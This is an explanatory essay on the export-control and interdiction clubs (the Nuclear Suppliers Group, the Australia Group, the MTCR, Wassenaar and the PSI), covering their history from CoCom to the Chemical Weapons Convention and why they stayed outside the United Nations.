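# Export-control and interdiction clubs that stayed outside the United Nations

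## What the clubs are and what United Nations status would have changed

Export controls are national rules that require firms to get their government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. Since 1949, small groups of states have agreed on which weapons-related goods to control. Since 2003, a larger group has cooperated to stop suspicious cargoes on their way to buyers. No treaty created any of these groups, and their founders did not ask the United Nations to adopt their rules. They are clubs, meaning limited groups of states that write rules for themselves and decide whom to admit.

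Five clubs matter most today. Four of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, are export control regimes. These are informal clubs whose members, called participating states, agree which goods each will license under its own national law. The fifth, the Proliferation Security Initiative, deals with shipments already under way. It is only loosely a club, since any state can join by endorsing a short declaration, the Statement of Interdiction Principles. States that have done so are called endorsing states.

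### One sale, step by step

Suppose a German firm sells a five-axis milling machine to an engineering company overseas. The machine can cut turbine blades for a power station, but also parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. This makes it a dual-use item, which is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

The firm's export staff first compare the machine's precision with the thresholds in a control list, which sets out the items that need an export licence. Germany applies the European Union's common list, and most of its entries come from texts that the four regimes negotiate. Machine tools appear in more than one of those texts, including those of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Wassenaar states relaxed their machine-tool controls in 2012, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page from the Nuclear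 Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that before its members add a dual-use item, they ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether control would be useful.

If the machine exceeds a threshold, the firm applies for a licence. German officials weigh the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the machine will end up somewhere else. No club votes on the application. If the officials refuse, they notify the other participating states, which are expected to consult Germany before approving a similar sale. This practice is called the no-undercut rule, and the Missile Technology Control Regime applies it to missile technology.

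A machine just below the threshold can still need a licence. Participating states added "catch-all" controls to the missile guidelines in 2003 and to the nuclear dual-use guidelines in 2004. These cover unlisted goods when the exporter or the government has reason to think the buyer wants them for a weapons programme.

Licensing does little once a dishonest buyer has the machine on a ship to another country. Interdiction is meant for that stage, and means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment on its way to the buyer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* describes methods that include searching ships that enter an endorsing state's waters, refusing aircraft permission to fly over, and grounding planes when they land to refuel. On the high seas, a boarding party normally needs the consent of the flag state, the state that registered the ship and whose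 law governs it there. The PSI covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and related materials, so it does not apply to a milling machine on its way to a tank factory, even though the shipment may break German export law.

### The five clubs compared

The clubs divide the work by type of weapon. The nuclear suppliers keep two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use. Selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The Dual-Use List covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as milling machines.

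The missile regime concentrates on rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Its participating states apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of complete systems with that capability, whatever the buyer's purpose, and prohibit the export of factories to produce them. The Australia Group handles chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for making them. Wassenaar has the widest remit. It covers conventional arms and dual-use technology in general, so its lists include many goods used in ordinary industry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revisions covering lasers common in car making, cameras, and equipment for surveying the seabed.

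| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement | Proliferation Security Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding year** | 1975 | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 (agreed December 1995) | 2003 |
| **Membership** | 48 states | 42 states and the European Union | 35 states | 42 states | 116 endorsing states |
| **Subject** | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; nuclear-related dual-use items | Chemical and biological weapons materials and equipment | Missiles, drones and their technology | Conventional arms; dual-use items | Shipments of weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials |
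| **How it decides** | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | No collective decisions on interdictions; each state acts on its own authority |
| **Secretariat** | None; Japan's mission in Vienna handles papers | Australia provides it | None; France's foreign ministry handles papers | Small office in Vienna | None |
| **China** | Yes, since 2004 | No | No | No | No |
| **India** | No | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, since 2016 | Yes, since 2017 | No |
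| **Russia** | Yes | No | Yes, since 1995 | Yes | No; took part 2004–2023 |

The figure for the Australia Group's size is the one the Australia Group (2026) gave after its June meeting in Paris. The count for the Initiative comes from the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024). It was unchanged in December 2025, when experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for the exercise described in AIDN's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). Russia's departure from the Initiative is harder to document. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025) says Russia's participation ended in 2023, and Russia is missing from the 2024 list. The same profile notes that Russia claims to follow the Australia Group's rules, although it has never been a member.

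All four regimes decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a change to the lists or the admission of a new member. India entered three regimes in less than two years but failed to win consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2016, as WorldECR (2018), a trade journal on export controls, reported. Each government decides alone on licences, however, so no other state can force it to make or refuse a sale.

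States outside a regime can adopt its rules without joining. A government adopts the nuclear guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have formally adhered to the missile guidelines, and Albania and Montenegro adhered to the Australia Group's in 2025. Adherents take on the same controls as participating states but have no vote on what the lists contain.

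### Three routes to universal rules

Governments have publicly promised to follow the regimes' guidelines, but the promise is only politically binding, so nobody can enforce it as a treaty duty. The founders preferred this arrangement, although a treaty, a binding resolution of the UN Security Council or a recommendation of the UN General Assembly could have given the guidelines wider authority.

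A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. When states negotiate by consensus, as they usually do on disarmament in Geneva, any one of them can block the text. Once the text is adopted, a state that dislikes it can normally refuse to join but cannot stop others from joining. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

That treaty does contain an export rule, Article III.2, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. Each party undertakes not to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce such material. The treaty does not list this equipment, so fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to discuss what it included. Even here,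 a small group had to turn a universal rule into something a customs officer could apply. Article III.2 does not cover the milling machine, because nobody designed it especially for nuclear work.

The Security Council can bind every UN member at once. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council has used this power on weapons-related trade. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to maintain domestic controls against proliferation, but lets each state draw up its own control list. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Resolution 1874 of 2009 authorised states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea when they had reasonable grounds to suspect it contained weapons-related material.

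No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, and questions that the UN Charter treats as important need two-thirds. However, resolutions on trade or arms are only recommendations. China has used the Assembly against the clubs, through the peaceful-uses resolutions of 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. These criticise restrictions on technology transfers but do not oblige any exporting state to change a licensing decision.

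UN status would have added little to Germany's power over the German sale, because Germany already has the right to control what leaves its territory. But a government outside the regimes can license a comparable machine the day after Germany refuses, and it breaks no law unless some other legal duty forbids the sale. A treaty would have closed that gap only for the states that ratified it. A Security Council resolution could have closed it everywhere, but China, which belongs to only one of the four regimes, could have vetoed the text. UN status would have made more difference to interdiction, since the Council can authorise searches that would otherwise require the flag state's consent.

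UN status would also have changed who did the drafting. Forty-eight governments now decide what goes on the nuclear lists. In a UN negotiation, the importing states would have had a say too, and they had a text to support their arguments.

### The peaceful-uses clauses

Three treaties combine a ban on weapons with a promise about technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to civil nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes a similar promise for biology and adds that parties should avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they apply the convention.

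Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than either. Parties to the convention agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under it and would impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. They also agree to review their national trade rules for consistency with the convention.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) points out that none of the three treaties obliges a state to sell, and that all three set conditions the importing state must meet before a transfer. The duty to "facilitate" exchange specifies no item, buyer, price or date, and the phrase "fullest possible" lets the supplier judge what is possible. Each treaty also forbids its parties to help others acquire the banned weapons (in the nuclear case, to help states without them), so a government that distrusts a buyer can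 cite the same treaty that promises exchange as grounds for refusing. Sellers are also often private firms, and no clause compels a firm to trade.

The dispute is over who decides whether a purpose is peaceful. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states, argue that the binding promise they made when they joined the conventions should suffice. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* records their complaint that the group is at odds with the exchange promised in Article X. Participating states reply that their controls serve the same ends as the conventions. But under a principle the nuclear suppliers adopted in 1994, a supplier should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer's state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

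The suppliers have the better case on the narrow legal question, since no clause entitles an importer to a particular machine. Importers have a stronger complaint about procedure, because a buyer in a state with a clean inspection record may still be refused, and no regime offers an appeal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group answers that its conditions apply equally to participants and outsiders, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot check the second claim, because refusal notices circulate only among the participating governments.

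### Effectiveness and legitimacy

Whether a control works is a separate question from whether other states accept it. A control is effective to the extent that it reduces or delays the acquisition it aims to prevent, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is difficult to make. The German refusal gained only a month if the buyer of the milling machine found an equivalent elsewhere in that time, but it may have gained years if the buyer had to learn to build one. Counts of refused licences and seized cargoes don't show which of these happened, and they leave out sales that firms never attempted because they expected a refusal.

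A club's legitimacy is the extent to which states, including non-members, accept its right to set and apply rules. The evidence for it is how governments vote, whether they seek to join, and whether they adopt the club's rules without being asked. These signs can conflict. SIPRI found that many states that supported the first three peaceful-uses resolutions, or abstained, had built national systems that apply the regimes' control lists. This is weak evidence of acceptance, since a government may copy a list simply to comply with Resolution 1540 or to reassure foreign suppliers.

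## Suppliers organize outside the United Nations, 1949–1990

The first post-war export club mainly targeted the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed any embargo in the UN Security Council. Suppliers of nuclear, chemical and missile technology formed four more groups before 1990. None of these targeted a permanent member of the Council, and the Soviet Union helped found one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so their decision to avoid the UN needs a separate explanation.

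### CoCom and its veto over individual sales

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They probably never put their agreement in writing, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that membership later grew to 17 states and that about 30 staff worked in an annex of the US Embassy in Paris. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement eventually replaced it.

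CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which included machine tools, jet engines and computers. By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government sent the request to Paris, where delegates met every week, and every member had to agree. Members were supposed to answer within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension if they had not decided. American officials often missed these deadlines because several departments in Washington had to approve each case.

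Members approved most requests. In 1977 they rejected 31 of the 1,087 they considered, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American firms also submitted a large share of the requests, probably because they led the world in computers.

A government that failed to persuade the committee could still declare a "national interest exception" and let the sale proceed. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that governments had done so only about twelve times in thirty years. More often, governments kept difficult cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

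CoCom's decisions had no legal force, so American aid did much to secure its members' early compliance. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Through the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states, but it never carried out the threat. By the mid-1950s, Europe's eastern trade was worth more than the aid.

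CoCom's unanimity rule could also work against the United States. In 1962 it wanted its allies to stop selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. American officials knew that Britain would block the embargo in CoCom, so they took the proposal to NATO. NATO passed the embargo, but Britain ignored it. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, an early-1980s summary released in 2008, describes how any one member could block a decision when members' trade and security interests diverged.

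Once an item was on the embargo list, the unanimity rule favoured the strictest member, because one objection could block its sale. The later supplier groups kept unanimity for writing their rules but not for licences.

### The Zangger Committee interprets a treaty

Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree which goods the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rule covered and on what conditions to sell them, a narrower task than CoCom's. They wanted common conditions so that no exporter could win a contract by asking for weaker safeguards. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chairman, Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor.

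In 1972 the members of the Zangger Committee agreed on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and the other for equipment. The committee's *History* sets out three conditions of supply. The buyer must not divert the nuclear material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and must not re-export the goods to another non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state accepts safeguards too.

The members put these terms into effect without a treaty, by exchanging notes in which each declared that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. Most then sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who circulated them at their request in September 1974 as information circular INFCIRC/209. The agency's members receive such circulars for information, not approval, so importing states could read the rules but had no opportunity to amend them.

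The arrangement was easy to update, and by 1990 the committee had added detail on heavy water, gas centrifuges, reprocessing and gaseous diffusion, each time by consensus. The Zangger Committee (2026) notes that the treaty's wider membership in effect endorsed its work at the 1985 review conference, without naming the committee. In 1990 a committee of the review conference urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's requirements when they supplied non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, but the full conference adopted no final declaration.

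The committee covered materials and equipment but not technology, meaning the designs and know-how a buyer would need to build its own plant. It also did not include France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty.

### France and the London meetings

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that in March, two months before the test, US officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger rules if they expected France to undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards.

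Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the meeting. The Soviet Union, Britain and Canada agreed to come, but West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France.

French officials feared that outsiders would see a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that the other suppliers would isolate France or press it to accept treaty obligations it had rejected. At their request, Kissinger assured them in a letter of April 1975 that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be "informal and confidential". French diplomats had predicted that such a group would settle on the least that all its members would accept. George Vest, a senior State Department official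 in the talks, replied that this was the nature of such activities.

Seven governments met in London later that month. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reported general agreement that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives with what they bought. The hardest dispute was over safeguards. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspection. France would require safeguards only for the goods supplied and the material produced with them. The French said full-scope safeguards would amount to imposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on states that had not joined it. Kissinger had favoured Canada's position on paper, but he would not risk losing France over it.

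The guidelines that the seven completed in November 1975 therefore left out full-scope safeguards, but they extended the Zangger rules to technology. If a supplier transfers the design of a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, the buyer must place under safeguards any other centrifuge plant it starts up within a period of at least twenty years. The text, later published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), counts each such plant as a copy, so the supplier does not have to prove that engineers reused the design. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs.

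### INFCIRC/254 and its reservations

The group grew to 15 states by 1977, including Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and East Germany. Its rules remained secret, and developing countries suspected a cartel. The State Department hesitated to publish guidelines that lacked full-scope safeguards but decided that secrecy was doing more harm. On 11 January 1978 the 15 governments sent their letters to the IAEA. A British minister told Parliament about them the next day, as Hansard (1978) records, and the agency circulated them in February as INFCIRC/254.

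In each letter, one government states that it "has decided" to act on the attached principles and hopes that others will do the same, rather than announcing an agreement. This form also let governments add reservations. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they could not yet fully apply the technology rules because they lacked suitable laws. The Soviet Union and three of its allies called for full-scope safeguards. Italy declared that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under the treaty, and singled out Article IV, the clause on peaceful uses. So even a supplier could see a possible conflict between the club's rules and the treaty's promise of exchange.

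Any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent. The United States pressed again for full-scope safeguards after President Carter took office in 1977, but France and West Germany resisted. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not resume until the early 1990s, although governments continued to use the guidelines. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) argues that members did not finish building the group until the 1990s. The declassified papers support this view, since requiring consensus had secured French membership but kept out the rule that several members most wanted.

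### Chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war

Governments founded the Australia Group in response to evidence from the United Nations. In March 1984 the Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran, where they spent six days examining bombs and patients. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified mustard gas in samples from an unexploded bomb and tabun, a nerve agent, in liquid that Iranian officials said came from another attack. The specialists unanimously concluded in their *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) that aerial bombs had delivered chemical weapons in the areas they inspected.

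The Australia Group's *History* credits the team with finding that Iraq had used these weapons and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. The specialists' formal conclusions, however, name neither the attacker nor any supplier, although Iranian witnesses in the report describe Iraqi aircraft. The evidence about suppliers must have come from elsewhere.

Several governments began licensing exports of certain chemicals in April 1984. Their rules differed, and buyers tried to get round them. Australia proposed in April 1985 that these governments compare their controls, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* stresses that they agreed to require export licences rather than ban exports. A government would refuse an export only if it was particularly concerned that someone would divert the goods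 to weapons. By 1990 the members had recognised a need to act on biological weapons as well.

In April 1987 Iran asked the UN for a mandatory embargo on exports to Iraq of chemical agents and the technology for making them, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. The Security Council instead called on states, in Resolution 612 of May 1988, to control chemical exports to both Iran and Iraq, which left each government to write its own rules.

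### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Canada, France, Italy, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, after several years of secret talks. Each adopted the same guidelines as national policy, without signing a treaty. They set the regime's payload and range threshold to cover missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, their initial concern. The founders had no missile treaty to interpret or enforce, so they could not claim, as the Zangger Committee did, to be explaining exporters' treaty obligations. Buyers also had no missile treaty that promised them technology.

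### What happens after a refusal

Outside CoCom, no committee could stop a member's sale, so a government that refused one had to worry about its partners. INFCIRC/254 did little to help. It told suppliers to consult on sensitive cases "as each deems appropriate", with no duty to report a refusal. The regimes later developed a more exact procedure, and the nuclear suppliers included it in their dual-use rules of 1992. The German milling machine shows how it works:

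1. **Application.** The German firm applies for a licence and states the machine's specifications, the buyer and the intended use.
2. **Denial.** German officials suspect that the buyer works for a secret enrichment programme and refuse the licence.
3. **Notification.** Germany sends the other participating states a confidential notice that identifies the machine and the buyer, so that their licensing officers can recognise a second attempt.
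4. **Consultation.** The buyer turns to a Swiss firm. Swiss officials find the German notice and, under the no-undercut rule, talk to Germany before they approve an essentially identical sale. Germany can explain its suspicions, including intelligence it would not put in a notice.
5. **Decision.** Switzerland decides for itself. If it refuses, it sends a notice of its own. If it approves after consulting, it has disappointed Germany but followed the procedure.

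If Switzerland sells without consulting, it breaks a promise that no court or regime can enforce. Germany can protest in private, raise the case at the next meeting, or share less intelligence with Switzerland. It may also be less willing to refuse the next order, since a German firm lost a sale and the buyer still got the machine. The fear of losing business to a partner gives governments a practical reason to keep the rule, but also to abandon it once they think others have.

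The procedure depends on officials recognising a repeat attempt at the same sale. The Australia Group's guidelines treat two sales of equipment as essentially identical if the specifications are the same or similar and the consignee is the same. A buyer can try to avoid a match by using a new front company or ordering a different model. Catch-all controls may still stop such an order, but only if an official becomes suspicious.

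### Why they chose informality

Secrecy is the best documented of the founders' motives. France insisted on confidential nuclear meetings. West German officials said in the late 1970s that they wanted CoCom to stay informal because ratification would have forced parliaments to debate the embargo openly. These officials expected CoCom to collapse if members had to acknowledge it formally. A secret treaty would also have been awkward for UN members, since Article 102 of the UN Charter requires them to register their treaties with the UN for publication.

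The Australia Group's founders wanted to act quickly and wrote of an "urgent need" to stop their industries from helping chemical weapons programmes. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. Kissinger's advisers recommended a small meeting of nuclear suppliers because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. They came close to admitting that they wanted to keep buyers from blocking the rules, but did not say so outright in the published papers. French officials worried about how the buyers' absence would look.

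Charles Lipson looked for more general causes in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). He argued that governments choose informality to avoid visible pledges, escape ratification, revise terms easily or reach agreement quickly. All four motives appear in these cases, but not every case shows all four. CoCom fits the points about visibility and ratification, and the Zangger list fits the one about revision. Speed explains much less about the missile regime, whose founders negotiated for years. Lipson also recognised that informal promises are easier to abandon, a weakness the no-undercut rule tries to manage.

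Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal, in *Organization without Delegation* (2013), examined bodies whose members meet regularly and share explicit expectations but have no founding treaty or independent secretariat. They argued that states use such bodies when they value flexibility and control over information more than binding commitments. The Australia Group fits this description well. CoCom is a harder case because it had a permanent staff and weekly meetings, as is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because it did not meet for over a decade. The nuclear case also complicates the argument about commitment, because suppliers who feared that France would undercut them had good reason to want a binding promise from it, but France would join only if the promise was not binding.

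In *The Origins of Informality* (2020), Charles Roger placed more weight on politics inside powerful states, arguing that legislative obstacles to treaties and the growth of specialised government agencies had pushed those states towards informal organisations. Domestic politics did affect CoCom. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some members might have had to withdraw if CoCom had become public, and noted Italy's reluctance to admit its membership at a time when the Communist Party won almost a third of the vote. But these pressures came mainly from the smaller allies, while Roger's theory concerns the most powerful states. In the nuclear talks, the main obstacle was French foreign policy. In the American papers on those talks, Kissinger worries about Paris and gives no sign of fearing a ratification fight in the Senate. This does not refute Roger, who set out to explain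 a long-term trend, but it limits how much his theory can explain about 1975.

None of these theories fully explains why buyers were absent, because informality and exclusion are separate choices. The seven suppliers could have signed a treaty closed to everyone else, or invited India, Brazil and Pakistan to informal talks. Excluding buyers kept them from blocking the rules, and keeping the arrangement informal let France take part without accepting a treaty it had rejected.

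## Longer control lists, the Wassenaar Arrangement and early objections, 1991–2002

In April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA sent inspectors to look for the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, so on paper it already met the strictest condition any supplier had proposed in London in 1975.

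Within months the inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi engineers were building electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used in the Second World War, and were developing gas centrifuges with help from German specialists. Iraqi buyers, often working through front companies, had ordered machine tools, vacuum pumps, high-strength steel and electronics from ordinary industrial firms, and the Trigger List covered few of these goods.

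Some governments had known more about exports to Iraq than they admitted. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned toolmaker in Coventry, sold computer-controlled lathes to Iraqi arms factories under British export licences. British customs prosecuted three of the company's executives, accusing them of deceiving the government about the machines' purpose. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after evidence from a former minister, Alan Clark, undermined that accusation. A longer control list would have made little difference to these sales, since the lathes already needed licences and the government granted them.

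### Two nuclear reforms for two kinds of buyer

The Nuclear Suppliers Group resumed meeting in March 1991. Its 27 members adopted a second list in Warsaw in April 1992, covering about 65 dual-use items, including machine tools, special steels and parts for detonators. Under the accompanying guidelines, a supplier should refuse a sale if the buyer would use the item in a nuclear explosive or in a nuclear plant outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

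The members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards for new contracts on Trigger List goods. France had kept this rule out of the 1975 guidelines but had since changed its policy, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

The dual-use list was the response to Iraq, which had accepted full-scope safeguards and built its secret plants anyway. The safeguards rule mainly affected India, Israel and Pakistan, which kept some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors. In 1995 the treaty's parties, most of them developing states, agreed without a vote that new supply contracts should require full-scope safeguards.

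Enforcement was weaker. The guidelines exempted goods essential to the safe operation of an existing plant, as well as older contracts. In 2001, Russia relied on the safety exemption to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. Most other members told Russia that they thought the exemption did not apply, but Russia delivered the fuel.

### Catch-all controls

In December 1990, the United States announced a catch-all rule covering unlisted goods bound for weapons programmes. Germany tightened its law after the discovery that a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta.

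The European Union adopted a common version in December 1994. If officials inform an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that already knows of such a use must inform the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. In 2000 the Union extended the rule to some goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo. If the German firm's milling machine falls below the threshold, the licensing office can still hold the export by sending the firm a letter about the buyer.

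The regimes adopted catch-all clauses more slowly than national governments did. In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first regime to include one in its guidelines, a year before the Missile Technology Control Regime.

These controls make trade less predictable for honest buyers because the controls depend on a foreign government's suspicions, which buyers cannot look up in a list before ordering. Importing states therefore had more reason to complain about the regimes in 2002 than in 1990.

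### CoCom closes and Russia joins its successor

CoCom lost its main target when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its members had begun helping East European governments set up export controls in 1990. In November 1992 they held the first meeting of a Cooperation Forum on relaxing the old restrictions, which 42 countries attended, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market.

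The 17 members started negotiating a successor that November but closed CoCom on 31 March 1994 before agreeing on one. Until they did, each kept applying the old restrictions under its own law.

The United States wanted Russia in the new body, but first it wanted Russia to stop arming Iran. In June 1995 Russia promised Washington to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to complete its existing ones by the end of 1999. This allowed 28 states, including Russia, to agree at The Hague in December 1995 to found the Wassenaar Arrangement. By July 1996 it had 33 founding members.

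Leaving Russia out would have weakened an arrangement meant to restrain arms sales from the start, because Russia was one of the biggest sellers and its arms industry badly needed customers. Membership also gave Russian officials a reason to build their own licensing system.

The founders divided CoCom's three lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took over the atomic energy list, and Wassenaar kept the munitions list with slight changes. A shorter dual-use list, graded by sensitivity, replaced the industrial list.

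### The Initial Elements

In July 1996 the participating states adopted their basic rules in a short document called the Initial Elements. Their stated aim was to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use technology, but they did not define the phrase. In 1998 they agreed on questions for judging an accumulation, about matters such as the regional balance of forces. Each government answers these questions for itself.

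The founding members declared that the Wassenaar Arrangement was not directed against any state or group of states and would not interfere with the right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. American officials said publicly that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea worried them most, but Russia's participation would have made it hard to agree on a common list of suspect countries.

The participating states' main obligation to one another is to report confidentially on their dealings with outsiders. Twice a year they report deliveries of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships, and summarize the sales of ordinary dual-use items they have refused. For more sensitive items, a government should report each refusal within 30 days, or 60 at most, and give twice-yearly totals of the sales it has approved.

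Under the Initial Elements, each licensing decision is the "sole responsibility" of the state concerned, and one state's refusal does not oblige others to refuse. If a government approves a sale that another participating state refused within the past three years, it should report this within 60 days. The Swiss officials in the earlier example would have to consult Germany before approving the milling machine under the nuclear suppliers' rules, but under Wassenaar's they could approve it and tell Germany afterwards. Wassenaar's rule is much weaker than the no-undercut rule, and far weaker than CoCom's veto.

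Wassenaar's Initial Elements call for consensus on every decision the arrangement itself takes, so list changes and admissions require consensus, as in the other regimes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's statement that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto over list revisions is therefore misleading.

### A lasting block

CoCom's consensus rule had worked among allies who disagreed about how tightly to control trade with the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's founders kept the rule for their control lists but admitted Russia as a member. Russia could then block any addition to the lists, even one meant to keep technology from its own armed forces.

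The founders provided no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and changing the consensus rule would require consensus. The other states therefore had their greatest influence over Russia before they admitted it. In November 2000 Russia told the United States that it would no longer honour the promise on arms sales to Iran that it had made to gain admission, but it remained a member.

Russia can block updates that would add new technology to the common lists, as it did after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It cannot remove an item on its own, because removal also requires consensus, and it cannot stop another state from controlling an unlisted item under national law.

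The founders could have avoided this by adopting majority voting, but that might have kept out other states besides Russia, since France had made consensus a condition of its entry into the nuclear group. A more modest option was a clause suspending any member that invaded another state. But in 1996 the founders were trying to show Russia that they no longer treated it as an enemy, and such a clause would have made that harder. They accepted a risk that looked small at the time, and they could not revisit the decision later without Russia's agreement.

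### The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Australia Group was the first of the clubs to face an organised demand that it dissolve. In 1992, as negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, developing states argued that the group would have no purpose once the convention was in force, because international inspectors would check that parties used chemicals peacefully and suppliers would no longer need a private list. Iran was among the most persistent of these states.

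In August 1992 Australia's ambassador answered them at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the convention. He said the group's members would review their controls in light of how the convention worked in practice, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. The group's members kept their lists after the convention took effect in April 1997.

The convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that parties must declare, omit hydrogen fluoride and sodium cyanide, both of which the Australia Group controls. The group also controls corrosion-resistant reactors, valves and pumps, whereas the schedules cover only chemicals. The convention's trade restrictions apply mainly to states that have not joined. A pharmaceutical firm in a country that has joined and passed every inspection may still need a licence from an Australia Group member to buy a reactor.

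Critics argue that Article XI forbids exactly this. The article's ban on trade restrictions extends to "those in any international agreements", and the Australia Group looks like such an agreement. Its members point to the next words, which limit the ban to restrictions "incompatible" with the convention's obligations. They add that exporters cannot obey the convention's ban on helping others acquire chemical weapons without asking where their goods will go, and that requiring a licence is not the same as refusing an export.

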